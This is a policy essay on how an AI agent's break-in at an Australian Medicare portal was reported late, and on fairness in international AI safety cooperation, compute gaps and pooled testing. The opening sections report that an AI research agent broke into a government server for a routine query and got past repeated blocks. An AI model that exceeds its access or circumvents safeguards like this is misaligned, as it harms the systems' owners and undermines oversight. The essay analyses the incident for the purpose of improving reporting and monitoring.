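| OpenAI finds and records the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI notifies Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Services Australia confirms it and tells the cyber agency | 10 to 15 September | 5 |
| The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute find out | 15 to 19 September | 4 |
| The government tells the public | 19 to 24 September | 5 |

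The email arrived about 83 days after the breach, and OpenAI didn't know about the breach for up to 54 of those days. The usual figure of 84 days counts from the breach's date in San Francisco, 18 June, to the email's date in Canberra, 10 September, when it was still 9 September in San Francisco.

#### How the two sides explained the delay

OpenAI said it took 29 days to send its email because it was "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. But the email still seems to have been inaccurate. It said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, while the company later said the model had retrieved some. The EU's code handles this problem better by requiring a quick first report and then updates.

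In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, OpenAI apologised for both the intrusion and its response. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October, where OpenAI conceded that it had handled the incident badly, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

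The Australian side made mistakes too. Services Australia rated the incident "low" in impact, and a briefing for its minister described it as having no regulatory implications. Neither assessment reflected the more worrying fact that an AI agent had broken into a government server to answer a routine research question, though both were reasonable if the only question was whether anyone had lost private data. The country's AI Safety Institute, which might have seen the significance of the break-in at once, heard nothing for nine days. It found out after someone in the minister's office texted Services Australia to ask whether it had contacted the institute.

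Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called OpenAI's delay and its use of a public mailbox unacceptable, and ordered a rapid review. On 10 November he accepted all 18 of its recommendations. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to report immediately when their models go rogue. But the review recommended only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, with a new regulator, and hasn't said how quickly companies will have to report.

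### What would have shortened the delay

A domestic AI model would have made almost no difference. Services Australia wasn't using OpenAI's model when the breach happened. The agent came over the internet from a company's research programme, and could have done so even if every Australian office had used Australian AI. If an Australian developer had made the agent, the government could have called the company directly and demanded its logs, but governments can't choose which country's agents visit their websites.

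The review has also renewed interest in local infrastructure. Head Topics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters* reports that the government wants leading AI companies to train and run frontier models in Australian data centres. This might make it easier to get evidence from models that run there, but it would not have helped with a model running in another country.

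Better monitoring in Australia could have saved the most time. The model left files on the server and, by Albanese's account, got past repeated blocks, so there were signs of the breach in June. If Services Australia had noticed them within a week, it would have known 11 weeks before OpenAI's email. Hugging Face's quick announcement shows that a victim can be faster than the developer. However, the attack on Hugging Face was much larger, and a single agent looking up medicine spending is easier to miss. A victim may also detect a break-in without being able to tell that an AI did it or whose AI it was.

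OpenAI's own monitoring could have saved nearly as much. The company says its current systems would have detected the activity and alerted staff to review it urgently. It has also cut off live internet access in these research environments, so models read stored copies of web pages instead. These changes should help protect websites in every country, if they work as OpenAI claims.

A legal duty to notify would have shortened the 29-day delay after OpenAI recorded the breach. A 72-hour limit would have made the email due by 15 August, 26 days before it came, and a 15-day limit would have saved 14 days. Neither would have shortened the first 54 days, because the notice period wouldn't have started. California already had a reporting law in force, but its wording probably didn't cover a breach that injured nobody and exposed aggregate statistics.

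A duty to report incidents should also name who receives the reports. If Australia had given developers a contact that was staffed at all hours, the warning would not have sat in an inbox for a day and a half. Providing such a contact costs very little and doesn't depend on who builds the AI.

The case gives little support to either strong sovereignty or its critics. Australia and the United States are allies, and Australia had no closed national AI stack that could have caused distrust. The warning was late because a company wasn't watching its own agents closely, had no duty to report what it found, and then wrote to the wrong address. Countries with separate national systems could have the same problems.

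### Why companies and governments withhold reports

#### Liability

A report can become evidence against the company that files it. Suppose a company expects to lose L if it reports an incident. If it stays silent, there is a probability q that someone exposes the incident anyway, and the company then loses L plus a penalty F for hiding it. A company that cared only about money would report when

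L < q(L + F), or F > L(1 − q)/q.

If a company that hides an incident has a one in five chance of being exposed, the penalty for silence has to be more than four times the cost of reporting to give the company a financial reason to report. California's law sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so a company facing those odds would stay silent whenever a report was likely to cost it more than $250,000.

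Monitoring by victims and protection for whistleblowers increase q, which lowers the penalty needed. At q = 0.8, the penalty has to exceed only 0.25L. Governments can also reduce the loss a company takes when it reports promptly. If that loss is half of L, then at q = 0.2 the penalty has to exceed 1.5L instead of 4L.

American aviation has used this second approach since the 1970s. Pilots and controllers report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. If the mistake was unintentional and the pilot reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty. The fourth recommendation of Australia's review was to explore similar protection for AI developers and others who disclose incidents and near misses. Its eighth was to consider a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. The risk of prosecution could give developers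 a stronger reason to keep quiet, unless the protection clearly covers the people who report.

The Saudi newspaper Okaz reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents. Both acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to report. Such a law would suit a company that already discloses its incidents, because its competitors would have to do the same.

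#### Security

Publishing a weakness before anyone has repaired it helps attackers, so it is sensible to delay a public announcement. OpenAI's reporting framework of 16 September puts incidents that affect other organisations on a "Slow Track". Tom's Hardware suggests this is why the Medicare case wasn't among the six OpenAI published that day. But the risk of helping attackers is a poor reason to delay telling the victim. The Medicare portal stayed online with an exploitable weakness until 15 September, and anyone else could have found it before then.

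Security is a more serious obstacle for governments. A warning to a foreign state may expose how a military system works, or reveal that intelligence officers were watching someone else's system. A state that builds its own frontier models will have more of these secrets to protect. It could still describe the danger and how to guard against it without naming the model or saying where the incident happened.

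#### Reputation

Governments, like companies, want to control bad news. On 18 September a member of the minister's staff asked whether OpenAI would announce the breach. The agency's head of information security replied that he would ask the company not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The government has since released the review's recommendations but not its findings.

Still, Albanese criticised OpenAI in public within days of learning about the breach. A prime minister can easily criticise an American company. He would have had more to lose if the agent had belonged to a national champion that his government had paid for and promoted. The obvious precedent is the Soviet government's silence after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. Moscow had still admitted nothing two days later, when workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. Within months, states agreed a convention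 that requires them to notify countries that a nuclear accident could affect. AI has no such treaty, and a faulty model is harder to detect from abroad than radiation. The risk that a government will hide failures is one of the better arguments against state-owned AI, although there is no documented case yet of a government hiding its own model's failure from other countries.

### The weakest part of present arrangements

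Wider evidence suggests that Australia's problems are common. The World Internet Conference's survey of 24 countries reported particularly clear gaps in incident reporting, the exchange of risk information across borders, joint exercises, emergency response and learning from past incidents. The survey used public information, so it may have missed confidential arrangements between allied intelligence agencies. But such arrangements would have been little help to Services Australia, because the Australian government took nine days to inform its own AI Safety Institute.

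Experts who work on AI security also want better reporting. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 people from industry, government and civil society. The group ranked sharing information and incidents second in importance, behind only a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI. For value for money, sharing came sixth and written plans for responding to incidents came third. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services, but those companies would gain more from the recommendations on testing and auditing than from those on reporting. The ranking shows what a small group thinks is worth doing, and doesn't measure how badly current arrangements work.

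Two governments could use exercises to test how they handle warnings about AI incidents, without either having to reveal a real weakness or admit a real mistake. They could agree that one will send the other a realistic warning about an AI agent, at an hour the recipient doesn't know in advance. They would then record how long the warning took to reach someone who could take a system offline, and whether the AI specialists heard about it. In Australia, such an exercise could have shown before September that a warning sent early on a Thursday might sit unread until Friday afternoon.

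## Whether cooperation between unequal countries is fair

Australia's parliament got an OpenAI executive to answer questions in person about the Medicare breach. A poorer country with a smaller market might have struggled to get a reply. Most countries are the weaker partner in joint safety work, and some defenders of sovereign AI argue that this makes the cooperation unfair, even when it works well.

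### The argument

The companies and governments that hold most of the world's AI computing power largely decide which dangers to test for, who may examine a model and when to release it. Other countries translate test questions, supply data about their languages and customs, and sign declarations. Their help improves the products and makes the process look international, but they get no vote on those decisions. Critics who call this digital colonialism compare the data and cheap labour used in AI to the raw materials that empires took from their colonies and sold back as finished goods.

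In *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026), writing from Asia, describe regulators who can't evaluate a frontier model and judges who can't rule on an automated decision. They argue that capacity "is also a matter of sovereignty", because a government without its own experts can't negotiate confidently with developers and may leave its lawmaking to foreign consultants. They want governments and researchers from the "Global Majority", roughly the developing world, to shape the frameworks for judging AI risks "rather than inherit them from frontier labs or Northern institutions".

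Officials made similar demands in a February 2026 debate, recorded in the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Uruguay's representative, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, called for their "fair inclusion" in shaping AI governance. Iran's representative said that the "voice of developing countries must be heard".

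Bąk and his co-authors object to who makes the decisions. They want trained regulators, auditors and incident responders, as well as tests in local languages. Neither they nor the Group of 77 asked for an entirely domestic AI stack.

### How unequal the countries are

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, compares countries' computing power and output of models. The panel's own members are spread across countries very differently from either.

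| | Computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters | Notable models produced in 2025 | Seats on the UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 59 (55%) | 2 (5%) |
| China | 15% | 35 (33%) | 2 (5%) |
| Rest of the world | 10% | 13 (12%) | 36 (90%) |

Private organisations produced 91 per cent of the notable models, so even the American government has less direct control than the table suggests. Five American companies hold about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Reuters.

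Other measures show a similar gap, but the figures differ. According to the World Bank's *Compute*, high-income countries had 97 per cent of the capacity of the world's top 500 high-performance computers in June 2025. All other countries shared the remaining 3 per cent, including China, which has 15 per cent on the UN panel's measure. The two lists evidently count different machines, but the poorest countries have almost nothing on either.

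Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, group countries by the AI chips that cloud companies have put there. The "Compute North" has chips suited to training models, the "Compute South" has chips better suited to running finished models, and "Compute Deserts" have neither. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports on Oxford research that found AI computing in 33 countries, 24 of which could train models. Brazil was the only country in South America with public cloud computing for AI, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

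A researcher in Nairobi can still rent a machine in Johannesburg or Dublin, so a country that hosts little or no AI computing isn't necessarily cut off from it. But Kenya's government can't inspect that machine or order its operator to keep it running. Even hosting a data centre may not give a government that control. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* examines 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and estimates that American companies operate 48 per cent of them, weighted by investment. The US government could regulate those companies even though the data centres are abroad.

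Other rich countries are also far behind the United States in computing power. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together have less computing power than one cluster that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. It found no major AI clusters operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea, though South Korea ran its own tests of AI agents.

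Cooperation can be fair even when countries have unequal resources. A small country can have a fair deal with a large one if it has a say in what they do, gets a reasonable share of the benefits and could refuse. Five questions help to judge whether a deal is fair: who sets the agenda, who gets access, who does the work, who gains, and who could leave without serious harm.

### Who sets the agenda

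Kenya is the only African country among the Network's ten members, and no member is from Latin America or South Asia. The members decide which abilities to test and which methods to recommend. A danger that mainly affects people in Peru or Bangladesh will get attention only if a member raises it.

Developing countries have much more influence at the United Nations. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the scientific panel, and no more than two members may share a nationality. Eight of the 40 members come from African countries and four from Latin America and the Caribbean. Africa therefore has 20 per cent of the seats, which is less than its 28 per cent share of UN member states but far more than its share of the Network. These figures are based on nationality, and a Nigerian or Senegalese scientist may well work at a North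 American university.

The panel presented its first report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports that more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the Dialogue. The panel's report cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. That estimate can't count the Dialogue as one of those discussions, because then at most 75 of the UN's 193 members could have attended.

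But neither UN body can set rules, and the panel's mandate excludes military AI. Even so, the United States representative, speaking "with sovereignty in mind", called both bodies an overreach and demanded a vote on the panel's members. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. So the country with the most powerful AI industry also appealed to sovereignty, in its case to keep other countries from having a say over that industry.

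The AI summit in Delhi in February 2026 was the first in the series to be held in a developing country. Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026) reports that 86 countries signed the summit's statement, which covered retraining workers and saving energy as well as safety. The organisers held the text back for a day to collect more signatures. The United States signed, after refusing to in Paris the year before, but the head of its delegation said, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

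Amba Kak, of the AI Now Institute, thought the wide support, and especially the American signature, showed that the text suited the industry. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more positive, calling the voluntary commitments "not completely inconsequential" and a basis for binding ones. Kak's point is hard to dismiss, because a government that rejects global governance is unlikely to have signed a text that created any. Developing countries now have considerable influence over what international meetings discuss, but very little over which tests developers must run.

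### Who gets access

AP (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said the scientific panel would let all states engage "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity. Anyone can read the panel's findings for free, which helps governments that can't afford their own experts. But the panel says that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. All countries can therefore read the same incomplete evidence, while a few institutes can also test unreleased models.

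The order against Fable 5 showed that rich allies can lose access to a model as suddenly as anyone else, but they usually have more to fall back on. The panel says most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and most UN members depend on systems they can't build, inspect or fully adapt.

Access to a model doesn't guarantee equal protection from its faults. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable text. The joint tests found an example in Telugu.

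### Who does the work

In the joint tests, Kenya wrote fraud scenarios and graded answers in Kiswahili, while Singapore and Britain led most of the technical work. The division of labour was reasonable and doesn't fit the image of poor countries supplying raw data while rich ones do the thinking.

The remaining work is less fairly distributed. The second joint test used 6,000 prompts in ten languages, about 600 per language. The UN panel estimates that more than 1,000 languages now have enough online speakers and data for developers to include them meaningfully in AI systems. At that rate, testing 1,000 languages would take 600,000 prompts, and fluent speakers would have to check the translations and many of the answers. Developers and universities already produce most tests in English. For many other languages, the cost will probably fall on the countries that can least afford it, unless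 developers or richer governments pay.

Bąk and colleagues also object to how institutions treat people who know AI's harms from experience. They want researchers to draw on the knowledge of workers, migrants and women targeted by AI-enabled abuse when deciding which risks to study, instead of consulting them after writing the policy. Kenya's institute did this to a limited extent in the joint tests by basing its scenarios on real frauds, but it chose the scenarios itself, and the victims of fraud might have chosen others.

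### Who gains

Developers gain from joint tests because governments find faults in their products at public expense. Users gain if developers fix those faults, but the joint tests didn't require them to. The published results of the agent tests use labels instead of the models' names, so a bank in Nairobi can't use the results to tell which product to avoid.

Governments and researchers gain skills and test materials, which may be worth more to a small institute than to a large one. Kenya's institute could use its fraud scenarios and the methods it learned from its partners to test other products.

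The distribution of economic gains is more worrying. The UN panel warns that a concentrated AI industry could charge high prices and shift income from workers to owners of capital, which would hurt countries that rely on taxing labour. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund on AI to help poorer countries develop their own capacity. McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* that such a fund could deepen dependence if large technology companies contribute the computing power, models and training. For example, a government might build its services around a donated model and later have to buy upgrades.

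McNeil describes a risk but gives no example of the fund doing this. The risk also depends heavily on the fund's terms. Money that a country could spend with any supplier would leave it freer than credit for one company's cloud, and open-weight models would let it keep what it had built if the donor left. But he is right that a policy can give more people access to AI while making the industry's concentration harder to reduce.

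### Who can afford to leave

The United States can refuse to support the UN panel without losing much, because it already has the models and the evaluators. If Kenya left the Network, it would lose partners and methods that it couldn't easily replace. Kenya has some leverage, because the Network's claim to be international would look weaker without its only African member. But this would probably win Kenya a better role in the tests, not access to unreleased models.

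In a simple bargaining model, a country that would do better on its own gets a larger share of the benefits of cooperation. Suppose joint safety work is worth 100 in total to two countries. Without it, the stronger country would get 60 from its own work and the weaker one would get nothing. A common assumption is that each country receives what it could get alone, plus half of the extra value from working together. The extra value is 40, so the stronger country gets 80 and the weaker one gets 20. The split is unequal, but the weaker country should accept it because it would get nothing otherwise.

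Now suppose the weaker country builds a testing institute that would be worth 20 to it even without cooperation. The total is still 100, but the split becomes 70 to 30. The weaker country's extra 10 comes entirely from its partner, so building the institute just to improve its bargaining position is worthwhile only if it costs less than 10. If the institute also finds faults that the partner would have missed, and so raises the total to 110, the weaker country gets 35 and the stronger one 75.

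The stronger country still gets less than its original 80. It would gain only if the institute added more than 20 to the total. A powerful country may therefore prefer giving its partners access to its own tests to helping them build rival institutes, even when those institutes would benefit the world overall.

Cooperation can also weaken a country's ability to leave. Suppose the weaker country has an institute worth 20 and gets 30 by cooperating. If it then lets its specialists go because its partner's tests seem good enough, its share falls to 20, and it would get nothing if it left. Cooperating would still be its best option, but it would be no better off than if it had kept its institute and worked alone.

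Dependence may also affect the rules a country is willing to write. The British think tank Chatham House argues that many developing countries put access to AI infrastructure ahead of regulation, and that fear of losing access to frontier technology has made middle powers less interested in strict rules. If this is right, unequal cooperation harms safety as well as fairness, because a government that fears losing a service may tolerate faults it would otherwise punish.

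### Fairness between governments and fairness to people

A fairer deal between governments may do little for the people they govern. EJIL: Talk! compared delegations' statements at the Geneva Dialogue. The Group of 77 and China's statement didn't mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither did Japan's or Türkiye's. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights. The most common demand across the statements was for access to AI and the ability to govern it.

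An omission from one statement is weak evidence of a government's intentions, especially when a bloc as varied as the Group of 77 had to agree on the wording. But national control of AI can protect a country from a foreign company and still leave its citizens exposed to their own government. A state that can inspect and modify a model could use those skills to remove a bias against its main language or to build better surveillance. People who defend sovereign AI on grounds of fairness should therefore also want courts, journalists and independent researchers to be able to examine the national system.

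### Do these countries neglect safety?

Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance reports that debates about AI sovereignty in middle powers and emerging economies focus on dependence, extraction and domination by larger states. The debates rarely cover shared catastrophic risks, such as AI-assisted biological attacks or agents that escape human control. These countries more readily recognise other risks, including job losses among informal workers and a fall in the value of the labour that poorer countries sell to global companies.

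IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that the UN received more than 1,500 written submissions in consultations before the Geneva Dialogue. Governments were the only group to rank building countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. This result combines rich and poor governments, so it doesn't show what developing countries wanted. Capacity and safety also overlap, because a government needs trained people before it can test a model or respond to an incident.

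A government can take catastrophe seriously and still reasonably spend its money on something else. Suppose a global AI catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of happening in a given year and would cost each of 100 countries 1,000. If one country spends 1 on prevention, it lowers the chance by 0.005 percentage points, which saves it 0.05 on average. If it spends the same amount on stopping mobile-money fraud, it saves 3, so a country acting alone does better to spend on stopping fraud. But if all 100 countries spend 1 on preventing the catastrophe, they lower the chance by half a percentage point and each saves 5 on average.

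On these invented numbers, no country is neglecting safety when it chooses to fight fraud, but all of them would be better off if they agreed to work on safety together instead. Poorer countries' priorities are therefore a reasonable response to how little they can achieve alone. This is also a good argument for international safety work, and for richer countries to pay more of the cost, since the main developers are in their territory and they have more power to reduce the danger.

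Catastrophic risk is a concern for poorer countries too. The UN panel thinks the global South is especially vulnerable to the misuse of AI because it has fewer resources for coping with the damage. A cyberattack that a wealthy bank could survive might stop payments across a country where most people depend on one mobile-money service. Bąk and colleagues admit that policymakers in their region have barely discussed catastrophic and existential risks. They object to other people defining those risks for them, and want a permanent UN group with members from every region to discuss the risks.

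### Would separate systems be fairer?

Poorer countries would have the most trouble replacing shared systems with their own. Chatham House cites an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026, and those companies have since raised their planned spending. Low-income countries can't match that, and most rich ones can't either. If France, Japan and Canada put their money into separate systems and stopped sharing tests, Kenya would lose useful partners without gaining a model of its own.

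Independent testing costs far less. Britain initially gave its AI institute £100 million over two years, or £50 million a year. That is a large sum for a poor country, but Africa's 54 states could split it equally for less than £1 million a year each. A regional institute could test the products that Africans use, train people from several countries and negotiate with developers on behalf of a much larger market. The states would still have to agree on where to put it and which languages to test first.

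Even a good regional institute couldn't force a developer to show it an unreleased model. Defenders of national capacity argue that a country needs more than an institute to be heard. Carnegie expects the countries that host AI data centres to shape who controls the technology and what values it reflects. Critics similarly say the EU writes strict rules without having "skin in the game", since it has few frontier companies and makes few advanced chips.

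The Network's membership gives some evidence against this view. Kenya is a member despite having very little computing power, while India and the United Arab Emirates, which have much larger AI programmes, do not belong. Membership isn't the same as influence, and India may have preferred other forums, but a country evidently doesn't need much of an AI stack to join the main group that tests models. Skilled evaluators also seem to have done more than any British frontier model to help Britain regain early access in October.

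### A greater say in shared bodies

If unfairness comes mainly from who makes the decisions, changing how shared bodies make them is the more direct remedy. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), Rebecca Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, proposes connecting the Network with the UN's scientific panel. She thinks this would bring a more global understanding to decisions about what to measure and how. She also wants a planned AI safety report from the global South to inform the same discussions as the surveys that Britain and Singapore have supported.

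The Network can test models but represents few countries, and the UN panel, which represents every region, doesn't test anything. They could address this mismatch without a treaty. The panel could ask the Network to investigate a particular danger, such as fraud in West African languages, and publish the reply. The Network could also add members from Latin America and South Asia, let each region choose some of the tests, and pay for the language experts.

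*The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026) points out that the UN's inclusiveness gives it legitimacy but makes it harder for members to agree on anything substantial. The first cycle of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance ended with an 18-page summary by its chairs, and governments will meet again in New York in May 2027. Bąk and colleagues want the process to produce a short list of projects, named people responsible for each, and regular progress reports. Otherwise, they fear it will be "widely attended, diplomatically discussed and generally ignored in substance".

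Komaitis thinks the aim should be to stop any single participant from controlling the knowledge needed to govern AI, but he doesn't think every participant needs an equal seat. This is a more modest idea of fairness than equal representation, and easier to put into practice. Kenya wouldn't need the same vote as the United States on every test, but it would need enough evidence and expertise to show when an American result was wrong for Kenya. Even so, knowledge alone wouldn't let Kenya stop a company from releasing a model.

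### A third stack

Some middle powers could try to escape dependence on American and Chinese AI systems by pooling their resources. The proposed "third stack" would combine open-source models with hardware from various suppliers. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance thinks this could work only if the members agreed on common standards for buying and using AI, so that suppliers would treat them as one large customer. The program sees similar reasoning behind the EU's efforts to gain more control over its technology.

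The memo warns that the members would face serious collective-action problems, and that the United States might see the project as a security threat and offer individual countries their own deals. Suppose ten countries join, each expects to gain 3, and the project fails if fewer than eight stay. The total gain would be 30, but the United States could break up the group for little more than 9 by offering three members slightly more than 3 each. Each member would also have a reason to accept an offer early, because those that stayed too long could lose what they had invested.

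At the Delhi summit, India and the United States signed a bilateral declaration promising an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". A separate deal like this would make a third stack harder to organise, though it doesn't show that Washington was trying to prevent one.

A third stack would also depend on chip suppliers that its members don't control. The UN panel reports that single companies hold at least 80 per cent of the world market at several stages of the AI supply chain. Europe could use ASML's lithography machines as leverage, but only by risking its own access to the chips.

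The project would not automatically be fair to the poorest countries either. If France, Germany and Japan paid for most of it, they would probably choose the models and write the standards, and Kenya might supply language data to Paris instead of California. Kenya would benefit somewhat from having a third supplier to bargain with, but it would need to ask the same five questions about the new arrangement.

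A pooled testing centre would be harder to break up than a pooled stack because it wouldn't need a huge market. Three countries could start one with open-weight models. If a fourth joined and later left for a better offer from Washington, the others could carry on.
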